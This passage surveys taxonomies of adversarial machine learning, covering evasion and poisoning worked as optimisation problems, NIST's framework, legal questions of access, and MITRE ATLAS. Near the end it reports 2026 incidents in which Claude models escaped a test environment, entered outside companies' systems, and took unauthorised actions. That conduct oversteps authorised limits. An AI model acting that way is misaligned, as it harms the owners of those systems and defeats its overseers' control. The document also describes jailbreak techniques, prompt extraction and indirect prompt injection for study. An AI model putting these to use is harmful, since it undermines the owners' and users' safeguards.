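The meaning of availability also changed. In 2006 it covered both missed intrusions and false alarms, if there were enough of them to make the system useless. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues associated it mainly with false alarms. An attack that makes a detector miss nearly every intrusion would count as an availability attack under the first definition and probably an integrity attack under the second. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares several authors with the earlier papers, gives both definitions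 on the same page.

Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker uses the model's responses to infer confidential information. They note that the 2006 scheme did not cover it. With three kinds of violation, the grid has twelve cells.

They also describe an attack whose classification depends on the level of analysis. An attacker adds junk traffic to a network while a detector is learning what normal traffic looks like, so the detector misses a later denial-of-service attack. Huang and colleagues class the poisoning as an integrity attack because it makes the detector miss something, although the attacker's final aim is to make the network unavailable. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues in effect fixed the level in advance, as reliability engineers do, by reserving "attack" for actions against the learning system and using "intrusion" for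 actions against the computers it protects.

The influence axis has lasted best, though usually under other names. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for example, defines poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially made points into the training data. It also gives a practical reason for studying such attacks, which is that outsiders can seldom edit an existing training database but can often contribute to the next one, for instance by sending malware to the decoy computers from which security companies collect samples.

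### Attack surface, capability and goal

*SoK*, a 2016 survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, extended the analysis from the learning algorithm to the whole system around it. The survey classified attacks by where attackers can act, what they know and can do, and what they want.

The first of these is the attack surface. In a self-driving car, a camera records a stop sign, software turns the picture into numbers, the model labels them, and the car brakes. An attacker could interfere at any of these stages. Someone with access to the numbers can change single pixels at will, while someone who can only put a sticker on the sign has to find a change that still works after the camera and software have processed it. The 2019 taxonomy lists these as two failure modes, perturbation and physical adversarial examples, but Papernot and colleagues treat them as one kind of attack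 at two points on the surface.

An attacker's capabilities depend on whether the model is being trained or already in use. During training, the weakest attacker can only read some of the data, which may be enough to train a substitute model and test attacks on it. Stronger attackers insert or alter records, and the strongest tamper with the learning algorithm itself. Once the model is in use, capabilities depend on whether the attack is white-box or black-box.

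Papernot and colleagues classified attackers' goals using the CIA triad plus privacy. They define integrity attacks as those that induce outputs of the attacker's choosing, a definition that applies to any model, not just a detector. They considered availability ill defined for a model in isolation. If an attacker causes a self-driving car's model to detect an obstacle that is not there, the model still produces output promptly, but the output is wrong, which is an integrity failure. If the car then stops and blocks a highway, the same attack also denies service to everyone behind it, which is an availability failure of the road.

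Papernot and colleagues left out the theft of data or models during training, because preventing it is an ordinary access control problem. They also left out the effects of AI on safety and referred readers to another survey on that subject. A scheme that classifies attacks by the attacker's capabilities and goals has no obvious place for accidents, which have no attacker.

Even Papernot, the lead author of this arrangement, did not use it consistently. Papernot's *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) sets aside what it calls the classic presentation, which contrasts attacks in training with attacks in use and sorts goals by the CIA triad.

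### Evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems

The contrast between attacks in use and attacks in training has an exact mathematical form. Let *h* be a trained classifier and *x* an input that it classifies correctly. In one common definition of evasion, the attacker looks for a change *r* such that

*h*(*x* + *r*) ≠ *h*(*x*), where no coordinate of *r* is larger than ε in either direction

The limit ε might be small enough that a person would not notice the change. Papernot and colleagues give a closely related version, in which the attacker picks a wrong answer and looks for the smallest change that produces it.

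For example, suppose a linear classifier with two features computes the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The input (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer is yes. An attacker who may change each coordinate by at most 0.4 can reduce the score by lowering *x*₁, which has a positive weight, and raising *x*₂, which has a negative weight. The altered input (0.6, 1.4) scores 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the answer becomes no.

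The score fell by 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2. In general, the largest possible fall is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so in this example any ε above one third would be enough. The sum grows with the number of features. In a picture of 10,000 pixels with weights of ±0.01, changing each pixel by only 0.01 can lower the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

If the 10,000 changes went up or down at random, most of them would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.01. The attacker moves it a hundred times as far by pushing every pixel in the harmful direction. But the definition of evasion does not require intent, so fog that happens to produce a suitable *r* also satisfies it. In the 2019 taxonomy, fog and the attacker would fall in different halves of the list.

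Neural networks are not linear, but an attacker can treat one as linear close to a given input. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

*x*\* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *y* is the correct answer, and *J* is the loss that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value would increase the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Papernot and colleagues report that a model that was then close to the best at classifying handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way.

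Other attacks limit the number of features changed instead of the size of each change. With one such method, Papernot and colleagues changed 4% of an image's features on average and produced the wrong answer they wanted 97% of the time. This kind of limit suits malware because an author may be able to change only some of a program's features without breaking it.

In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, which affects predictions only through the learning algorithm. The attacker therefore faces two nested optimisation problems, as in the warfarin attack, and the inner one is the developer's training of the model.

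A simple detector illustrates the two levels. It computes the average θ of its past readings and flags any reading more than 3 away from θ. The average minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so computing it solves the inner problem. Suppose nine genuine readings average 0 and the attacker wants a reading of 4 to pass, which requires θ to rise to at least 1. A single false reading of 10 would raise θ to 10 ÷ 10 = 1, but the detector would flag that reading and leave it out of the average.

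The attacker instead submits a reading of 3, just inside the limit, which moves the average to 0.3. The next false reading can be 3.3, which moves it to 0.57. Two more, of 3.57 and 3.82, bring it to 1.05, and the detector now accepts a 4. Papernot and colleagues describe a real attack that used the same principle against a detector that periodically retrained on recent data. Huang and colleagues call such gradual poisoning a "boiling frog" attack. In their tests, they increased the junk traffic by 1% to 15% a week. The faster schedules blinded the detector within weeks, while the slower ones took longer but were harder to notice.

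For most models, the attacker cannot solve the inner problem by hand and may have to retrain the model to test each candidate record, which takes a lot of computation. There is also a theoretical limit on how much poisoning a learner can withstand. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of at most ε if an attacker controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) or more of the training data, a result recounted by both Barreno et al. and Papernot et al. Here ε is an error rate, not the limit on changes above. For a 10% error rate, the fraction is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%.

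That is a worst-case bound, and attackers may need far less. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its own taxonomy in January 2024, co-author Alina Oprea said controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough.

In the formal definitions, evasion changes *x* and leaves θ fixed, while poisoning changes θ through the data. An attack on a real system can involve both. Each false reading in the example was both an input to a working detector and a piece of training data. A backdoor planted by poisoning requires both changes, because the attacker must first train the model to respond to a trigger and then submit an input containing it. Barreno and colleagues' game allows for this, since a causative attacker may also choose the later inputs, but a scheme that files each attack under either training or use does not.

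### NIST's taxonomy from 2019 to 2025

NIST published the first draft of *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* on 30 October 2019, a few weeks before Microsoft released the Harvard taxonomy. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) searched for surveys of attacks and defences by keyword, reviewed more than a dozen, and kept the themes and terms that seemed most common. Their sources included Barreno's and Papernot's papers. Tabassi and colleagues observed that the surveys often cited the same work, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks.

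Earlier writers had treated consequences as part of an attack, as the attacker's goal. Tabassi and colleagues instead separated attacks, defences and consequences, because the outcome also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker intended. For example, someone who tries to make a car misread a stop sign may only make the model less confident, and a cautious car might then slow down. This separation would have been useful for recording incidents, because an investigator can often see what happened without knowing what the attacker was trying to do.

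Tabassi and colleagues excluded design flaws, biased data and other unintentional causes from their draft. They invited comments until mid-December 2019, and researchers at CERT were among those who responded. NIST never finalized the draft, but withdrew it on 8 March 2023 and replaced it with a new one, AI 100-2. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) is the finished version, known as the 2023 edition although NIST approved it in January 2024. Cisco, whose researchers helped write the next edition, says the 2023 edition focused on predictive AI, such as classifiers, and covered generative AI only in a preliminary way.

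The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), first divides systems into predictive and generative, then sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and gives most of them an identifier. Evasion, for instance, is NISTAML.022, where the 02 stands for integrity. This edition drops the draft's separate dimension for consequences and again classifies attacks mainly by the property the attacker seeks to violate.

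| Heading | Identifier | Examples in predictive AI | Examples in generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | NISTAML.01 | Data poisoning, energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning, prompt injection |
| Integrity | NISTAML.02 | Evasion, targeted poisoning, backdoors | Targeted poisoning, prompt injection |
| Privacy | NISTAML.03 | Model extraction, membership inference | Prompt extraction, prompt injection |
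| Misuse | NISTAML.04 | – | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain | NISTAML.05 | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

The last heading, supply chain, does not fit the others because it names a route by which an attack arrives, and an attacker who uses that route may want to violate any of the properties listed above it. The attacks under the headings also overlap. Model poisoning has three identifiers, while prompt injection has one but appears under four headings. Counting attacks by objective therefore requires knowing what each attacker wanted.

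Vassilev and colleagues also describe what the attacker must control. For predictive systems, they list six capabilities, including training data control, model control, source code control, and query access. They classify the attacker's knowledge separately, with a "gray-box" category for partial knowledge. They apply this label to a version of the warfarin attack in which the attacker lacked only the training data. The warfarin paper called that version black-box, while Papernot and colleagues would call it white-box because the attacker had some information about the model. Vassilev and colleagues class indiscriminate poisoning as an availability attack, as does the warfarin paper; Oprea is an author of both.

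Two attacks in the 2025 edition show the value of Barreno and colleagues' method. An energy-latency attack needs only query access and interferes with a model's timely service, so it is an exploratory availability attack. In 2010 that cell contained little but ordinary denial of service and the hypothetical flood of pictures, but researchers have since developed such attacks on neural networks that process images and language. In the other attack, property inference, the attacker learns a general fact about the training data, such as the share of records from one demographic group. Researchers found that poisoning the data first can make this easier. Poisoning for this purpose is a causative attack on privacy, a category that Huang and colleagues' twelve cells cover.

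The generative half of the taxonomy reflects how companies build generative AI systems. One company may collect the data, a second train the model and a third connect it to customers' documents, and attackers can reach each company in different ways. Vassilev and colleagues therefore add "resource control", an attacker's ability to change a document or web page that the model will read. This ability distinguishes indirect prompt injection from a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user.

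One classification of direct attacks groups jailbreaks, which get around restrictions on a model's output, partly by why they work. Some exploit conflicts between the model's training goals. For example, an attacker may tell the model to begin its reply by agreeing, and rely on its tendency to follow instructions. Others use input that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as Morse code or a less common language. This grouping is more useful to a developer than a list of tricks because each group suggests a gap in the training. Direct prompting can also reveal secrets, such as a developer's hidden instructions. For some combinations of model and dataset, researchers recovered more than 60% of these instructions with a few fixed queries.

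Misuse is an attacker's objective that applies only to generative systems. The attacker wants to get around the system owner's restrictions, for instance to obtain instructions for causing harm. Vassilev and colleagues do not specify kinds of misuse, because the same techniques work for many of them. The category makes sense in practice, since the person harmed may have no connection with the system. However, it overlaps with integrity, because a successful jailbreak also meets their definition of an integrity violation, which is making a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants.

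Vassilev and colleagues do not claim that their taxonomy is exhaustive, since the field has produced more than 11,000 papers since 2021. It excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding computers to other taxonomies. They do not recommend how much risk to accept, because this depends on the application. Their guidance is voluntary, and they warn that many of the defences they describe are unproven and may fail against new attacks.

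Researchers have also found evidence that real attackers don't always behave as the formal definitions suggest. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without solving an optimisation problem. These pages count as evasion because of their purpose, but a definition that requires a tiny, calculated change would exclude them.

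In a presentation, Vassilev described the taxonomy as "maintained annually" and listed an edition with no year yet, but no new edition seems to have followed the 2025 one so far. NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 edition lists no successor, though it records a corrected file in April 2025 and an error in the index of attacks that has yet to be fixed. An entry that the OECD (2026) added to its catalogue of AI policies in May also describes the 2025 edition.

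### Risks by component

These schemes all start with an adversary, whereas *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) starts with the system. McGraw and colleagues worked at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group founded on the view that engineers should build security in from the beginning. Coverage of attacks on machine learning reminded them of the 1990s, when the press reported each new software exploit and companies fixed one bug at a time. They thought this cycle, known as "penetrate and patch", had distracted people from asking why the software was so bad. In their view, engineers can learn from a catalogue of attacks what has gone wrong elsewhere, but not how to design a secure system.

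McGraw and colleagues divided a generic machine learning system into nine components: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. They identified 78 risks by asking what could go wrong with each component. Each risk's label gives its component, a number and a short name, such as "raw:8:looping". To use the list, an engineer matches the components to a real system, as McGraw and colleagues did for Google's translation service, and reviews the risks of each.

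Many of these risks need no attacker. "Looping" happens when a model's output ends up in its own training data. Google's translation service was rumoured to have learned from web pages it had translated itself. A model may also learn from information stored with a picture. If all the training photographs of dogs come from professional cameras and all those of cats from social media, it may learn to recognise the camera. Someone looking only for attacks might miss both problems, though an attacker could exploit them. McGraw and colleagues deliberately included such risks, arguing that a fragile and unreliable system cannot be secure.

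They also criticised earlier work for confusing the security of machine learning with its use as a security tool, citing Barreno as an example. This seems fair for the integrity axis, which only makes sense for a model used to guard something. It does not apply to the influence axis, because anyone who trains a model can ask who controls the data.

Dividing risks by component leaves out who could exploit them, with what access, and for what purpose, because the generic system has no attacker in it. The 78 entries also mix attacks, conditions such as untrustworthy data sources, and items that are closer to advice. McGraw and colleagues admit that the list is "somewhat dauntingly large" and pick out ten risks as the most important. The first two are adversarial examples and data poisoning, which are also the staples of the attack catalogues.

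An attack can also pass through several components. The third of McGraw and colleagues' top ten risks is the manipulation of a system that keeps learning while in use, as in the boiling frog attacks. To find it in the full list, an engineer has to consult separate entries under datasets, learning algorithm and inference algorithm, whereas Barreno and colleagues would place it on the causative side of their grid. McGraw and colleagues connected such entries with cross-references and included a simple taxonomy of known attacks based on the same nine components.

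## Arguments over intent, access and security policy

McGraw and colleagues began with a system's components, and most other schemes begin with an attacker. In January 2020, April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed starting with a security policy, the rules that define what a system must protect and who may do what with it. In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, their response to the first draft of NIST's taxonomy, they argue that a system can be secure only relative to such a policy.

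### The winter hat

Galyardt and colleagues imagine the same machine learning model used in two places. The model counts the people in each frame of a video. Its owner can also switch on or off a logging feature that saves a small image of each person counted.

One owner uses the model as an extra check on a door that opens with a badge and a PIN. The security policy forbids anyone to enter without both, and logging helps with audits. The other owner, a national pharmacy chain, uses the model to count customers waiting in line to plan staffing and marketing. Anyone may enter the shop, but the chain's policy restricts who may see the counts and protects customers' identities, so logging must stay off. An adversary there might want to turn logging on to collect the images.

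Now suppose the model tends to miss people in winter hats. At the door this is a security risk, because someone in a hat could slip in behind an employee. In the shop it only makes the counts less accurate. The chain might struggle to compare branches in cold and warm regions, but nobody has broken a security rule.

Galyardt and colleagues then consider a wearer who intends to deceive, an adversary who uses published methods to make a hat that fools this particular model. The hat leads to a security violation at the door but is still only a robustness problem in the shop. They conclude that the wearer's intent does not determine whether an outcome is a security violation.

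The 2019 taxonomy, which first divides failures by intent, would sort the same hats differently. In the table below, the answers by security policy come from Galyardt and colleagues, except the one for the forgetful employee, whom they do not discuss. The answers by intent seem to follow from the 2019 taxonomy's definitions, though it does not include this example.

| Case | By intent (2019 taxonomy) | By security policy (Galyardt and colleagues) |
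|---|---|---|
| An employee in an ordinary hat forgets to badge in, and the model misses them | Unintentional | Security violation |
| An intruder in a specially made hat gets through the door | Intentional | Security violation |
| The model misses a customer in an ordinary hat | Unintentional | Robustness problem |
| The model misses a customer in a specially made hat | Intentional | Robustness problem |

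The policy column is more useful to the people who manage the door, because they need to stop both the employee and the intruder, and the video may not show which is which. The chain's security team can leave both kinds of hat to whoever maintains the model.

But this criterion is only as good as the policy. Suppose a rival pays people in specially made hats to stand in line, so that the chain underestimates demand and cuts staff. The chain would probably call this an attack, although its policy does not require accurate counts. It could add accuracy to the policy afterwards, but then whether something counts as an attack depends on whether someone foresaw it, which is a problem for a taxonomy meant to help people foresee attacks.

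Knowing whether a failure was intentional also helps predict what will happen next. If the door's owner retrains the model to notice people in hats, ordinary hats will stop fooling it, but an adversary may switch to an umbrella. Intent also affects how often failures happen. If the model misses one ordinary hat in 200, the owner can estimate how many people will get through by accident, but an adversary who has found a hat that works will wear it every time.

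Galyardt and colleagues recommend that NIST add a term for the adversary's goals and objectives, taken from the Diamond Model, a framework that security analysts use to study an adversary's attacks over time. An investigator could then record the motive alongside the policy violation, but would not need to know the motive to recognise the violation. Intent also matters in law, because prosecutors usually have to prove some form of it.

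### Attack, technique, integrity and privacy

The same comments include a long table of terms that NIST's draft used differently from NIST's own security publications, whose terms NIST collects in a public glossary. The draft had taken its vocabulary from machine learning research.

| Term | In the draft or the research behind it | In established security usage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A method, such as poisoning | An intentional act that tries to violate a system's security policy |
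| Technique | An attack or a type of attack | A fairly detailed description of an adversary's behaviour, within a broader tactic |
| Integrity | Often the correctness of a model's outputs | Protection of information against improper modification or destruction |
| Privacy | A kind of confidentiality | Restricted access to personal information under law and policy, and also a human right |

These differences could cause confusion. When a researcher announces a new attack on face recognition, an incident responder might think someone has broken into a system, although the researcher may only have tried a method in a laboratory. Security staff would call the method a tactic, technique or procedure. Galyardt and colleagues recommend that "attack", when it means an event, follow a definition from the IETF, which writes internet standards.

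They also prefer "adversary" to "attacker", because NIST's definition of an attacker requires knowing the person's intentions. An adversary is an entity that lacks authorisation to access or modify information, or that works to defeat the protections around it. The defender sets the authorisations and protections, and so can know whether someone has breached them. Yet their recommended definition of "attack" begins with an intentional act, so the employee who forgot to badge in caused a security incident without an attack. The definitions are consistent, but an analyst still has to judge intent before calling something an attack.

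The draft's definitions also concentrated on classifiers, as most of the research did. It described poisoning as an attempt to increase the number of misclassified samples. The 2019 taxonomy's main example of poisoning does not fit that definition, because the warfarin model predicts a dose, not a class. Galyardt and colleagues point out that an adversary can also poison a model that groups unlabelled data, for instance by making it group unrelated items together. The draft defined an adversarial example as an input altered to produce a wrong answer, which implicitly assumed a classifier too. Other definitions that built on this one, including the definition of software that detects such inputs, had the same gap. A reader responsible for another kind of system might have concluded that these attacks did not apply to it. NIST's 2025 edition defines an integrity violation in terms of a system's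 intended objectives, so the definition applies to any model.

A diagram of a working system revealed other omissions. The system's owner keeps benchmark data to check that the model still performs well. An adversary who corrupts these data can make a good model appear to fail, so that the owner wastes money on retraining, or make a failing model appear sound. The draft had a category only for the first attack. The 2019 taxonomy does not clearly cover either, because its poisoning mode concerns the training phase.

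Galyardt and colleagues concede that security itself has no universally accepted glossary, since standards bodies, incident response teams and the US military each keep their own. They therefore asked NIST to map the research terms onto NIST's own definitions rather than reconcile all the glossaries.

### Whether an altered X-ray violates access

The 2019 taxonomy by Siva Kumar and colleagues has a column for whether each attack violates the traditional notion of access. For perturbation attacks they tentatively answer no, writing that "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system". For example, an attacker can alter an X-ray offline and submit it the same way a legitimate user submits a genuine one.

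Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, objected to this example in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He imagined a clinical system that keeps its X-rays in a data store. An attacker might obtain a scan and alter it elsewhere, but would need write permission to put it back. Altering the file is also tampering, one of the six threats in STRIDE, a standard threat-modelling checklist, so by that measure the attack includes at least one traditional misuse.

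Both answers can be right, depending on the attacker's position in a particular system. A patient who uploads their own scans to an app can submit an altered one without special permission, but an outsider can't if the scans go straight from the machine to a hospital's data store. For this reason, Shostack called the column a "poster child" for drawing diagrams. Shostack also suggested defining "misuse" and "traditional notions" precisely.

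The column has a similar problem at its other end. The answer is yes for the software dependencies example, in which an adversary sends a corrupt image that triggers a bug in the supporting software. But this adversary also submits a picture through the ordinary channel. Siva Kumar and colleagues explain the answer by saying that a trusted party is misusing its access, which hardly describes an outsider with a corrupt image. A better reason might be that the bug lets the image do something no user's input should be able to do, whereas the model processes a perturbed image in the normal way. The answer would then depend less on the channel than on what happens after the input arrives.

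### What access means in US computer-crime law

The authors had a legal reason to record access. Four of the five had already written *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018), on how American law might respond to attacks on machine learning. Liability under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, depends largely on whether access was authorised. In the taxonomy's supply-chain entry, they ask whether someone who tampers with a published model can be punished under the Act.

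The act's two most relevant provisions concern access and damage. The access provision makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and thereby obtain information. The damage provision makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and so intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The act defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. This definition does not mention confidentiality, so of the two provisions, only the access provision could cover someone who only learns secrets.

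Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues thought some cases were easy. An attacker who alters a model while someone downloads it over an insecure connection has knowingly accessed and changed it without permission. Poisoning medical data could plausibly count as damage. They were less sure about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to learn from what people told it, because it is hard to say when harmless messages become malicious or when such a system is damaged.

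*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applies the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to five hypothetical cases. In one, the founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant, and a car misreads one and injures someone. In another, a shoplifter wears make-up that makes a shop's face-recognition system mistake her for someone else, though it does not fool the staff. In the stop-sign case, a prosecutor could argue that the altered sign transmits information to the car and endangers the public. The defence could answer that the founder did not bypass any security measure, and that a change to the scenery is hardly a "transmission".

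The same arguments apply to the shoplifter, although she has a right to wear make-up, whereas the founder has no right to alter a road sign. Calo and colleagues worried that courts would find it hard to punish the dangerous trick without also threatening people who use make-up to avoid surveillance. They found arguments on both sides in their other cases too. Teenagers who taught a public credit-rating model that skateboarders are cautious might have planted a hidden flaw or only played by badly designed rules. One court had taken the second view of a gambler who found a sequence of buttons that made a poker machine pay out, holding that the machine was a computer under the act but that the gambler had not hacked it.

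In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined eight of the taxonomy's eleven attacks. They assumed that the attacker was a legitimate user of a paid service, under terms of use modelled on Google's. At the time, American appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. The narrow reading requires the user to get round a technical barrier, while under the broad reading breaking the terms of use could be enough. The table includes the 2019 taxonomy's entries for comparison.

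| Attack | Access violation in the 2019 taxonomy? | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | No | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing | No | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | No | Possible | Yes |
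| Supply chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software dependencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The taxonomy's answers match the narrow reading in every row, but Siva Kumar and Albert worked on both papers, so the match is less significant than it looks. For a lawyer, a "no" in the column suggests that the narrow access offence does not apply, but an attacker who poisons or reprograms a model may still be guilty of causing damage.

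The damage column is harder to defend. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues find no damage in evasion, because the attack does not impair the system's integrity or availability. Yet the 2019 taxonomy lists evasion as an attack on integrity, and the group that wrote it had suggested in 2018 that prosecutors might treat an altered cheque, which a bank's software reads as a larger sum, as code that causes damage. The column does count reprogramming as damage, but a classifier tricked into counting squares still works normally for everybody else, so it is unclear why this impairs the system if evasion does not. The different meanings of "integrity" could therefore affect whether a court convicts someone.

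Intellectual property law may not protect models from theft. After researchers showed how to steal models through their public interfaces, one affected company replied that intellectual property law was still an important deterrent. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues doubted this. Copyright protects a program's particular code, not what the program does, and a stolen model is unlikely to reproduce the code. Trade secret law might help, but only if the owner took reasonable precautions.

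### Van Buren and prompt injection

The Supreme Court resolved most of the disagreement over access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a police database for a licence plate. His credentials were valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The court ruled that he had not broken the access provision, because it covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer they may not enter, not people who have a bad motive for obtaining information they are allowed to access. The court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it.

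The ruling is close to the narrow reading, as Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues had predicted. They expected such a ruling to improve security, because companies could no longer rely on their terms of use and would have to build technical defences. The ruling also separates two meanings of "intent". A defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally, but an improper purpose does not turn permitted access into an offence.

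The court left open whether contracts and policies count as gates, or only technical barriers do. In *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* (2021), Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had co-written the 2020 paper, found this baffling because Van Buren had only broken a policy. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says it is still unclear whether terms of service or a cease-and-desist letter can close a gate.

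Language models complicate the test, because a user may get past a restriction by rewording a request. For example, a model that refuses to write a password-cracking tool might write one when asked for an example for a cybersecurity class. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) considers it a stretch to call this hacking, since the user has neither faked a password nor bypassed a restriction in the code. An article in Lawfare argues instead that manipulating AI by prompt injection can be a computer crime, though it accepts that some prompt injection may be protected speech or security research.

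Indirect prompt injection differs because the attacker may never use the victim's system. For example, an attacker might publish a web page with a hidden instruction that makes an assistant forward its user's mail. The user had authorised the assistant to handle the mail, and the attacker only published the page. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* concludes that, on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody has exceeded their authorised access.

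The article compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for ordinary text. Orin Kerr, a legal scholar, considers SQL injection unauthorised because it is contrary to the form's intended function. The comparison is helpful if courts look at intended function, but less so if they look for a technical gate, because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream. The damage provision might cover an injected instruction to delete the user's mail, but it is less likely to cover an instruction to forward the mail, which leaves it intact.

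*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report that Spring and Siva Kumar helped write, suggests that prosecutors could also bring wire fraud charges over many attacks that cause financial losses. It also cites a 2022 Justice Department policy that prosecutors should decline cases of good-faith security research. Under this policy, if two people send a model identical queries, their reasons for doing so can determine whether each is charged. In 2025, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* still called the act's application to attacks on AI a significant open question.

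### When the model breaks into other people's systems

The disputes so far concern people who attack a model. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that models in a security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic then searched its own records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems. Each model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected.

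Anthropic did not apply the 2019 taxonomy, but by that taxonomy's definitions these would be unintentional failures, because nobody was attacking the models or trying to subvert the system. "Side effects" is probably the closest mode, since the models harmed their surroundings while pursuing an assigned goal. "Incomplete testing" is also relevant, because Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

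This classification leaves out the break-ins, because the 2019 taxonomy records access violations only for intentional failures. It has no category for an unintentional failure in which a system enters someone else's computers without permission. The companies that owned those computers would have good reason to call the same events attacks. The model even fits the NIST definition of an adversary that Galyardt and colleagues preferred, which is an entity not authorised to access the information. By their criterion, the owners suffered security violations, whatever the cause. The two answers differ because the taxonomy classifies failures of the model but not of the systems it broke into.

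Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos saw the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's first disclosure. This partly fits the four incidents, since Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as planned would have prevented them. But a containment failure does not explain a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

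Anthropic's view of the cause changed within two months. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. One model recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped once it concluded that its surroundings were real. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements alone. Any classification based on the models' intent would have had to change as well, even though the record of whose systems they entered stayed the same.

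Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's analysis of the incidents, that under American law no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. They see a possible case against a company that disables a model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks, because another provision of the act covers recklessly causing damage. But under that provision the unauthorised access must still be intentional.

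The closest precedent they cite is the conviction of Robert Morris, who wrote the Internet Worm. An appeals court upheld it in 1991, although the Worm had spread and caused damage without further direction from him. But Morris had released the Worm on purpose, while Anthropic had not meant its models to reach the internet.

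## Evidence from recorded attacks and vulnerability databases

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that machine learning researchers and security analysts mean different things by "threat model". Researchers assume what an attacker can do, often in a way that keeps the mathematics manageable, such as by limiting how far each pixel may change. Analysts investigate what attackers can do or have done. The pixel limit looks odd to them because computers usually either let someone alter a file or don't, and an attacker who can alter it has little reason to stop at small changes.

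Analysts therefore tend to prefer schemes based on records. Some of these record attacks, others record flaws in products, and others record harm.

### From the threat matrix to ATLAS

Microsoft released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020 with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that manages the CVE and CWE catalogues. Eleven organisations contributed, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Unlike the 2019 taxonomy, the matrix was mainly for security analysts. Many already used ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave inside computer networks, so Microsoft gave the matrix the same layout.

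Each column of the matrix is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. The techniques listed under each tactic are methods of achieving it. Case studies describe particular attacks as a series of steps, each with its tactic and technique. MITRE relaunched the matrix in 2021 as ATLAS, a public knowledge base. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, 14 of its 16 tactics come from ATT&CK. The two new ones are AI model access, which ranges from sending queries to holding a copy of the parameters, and AI attack staging, in which the attacker prepares for the attack, for example by training a substitute model.

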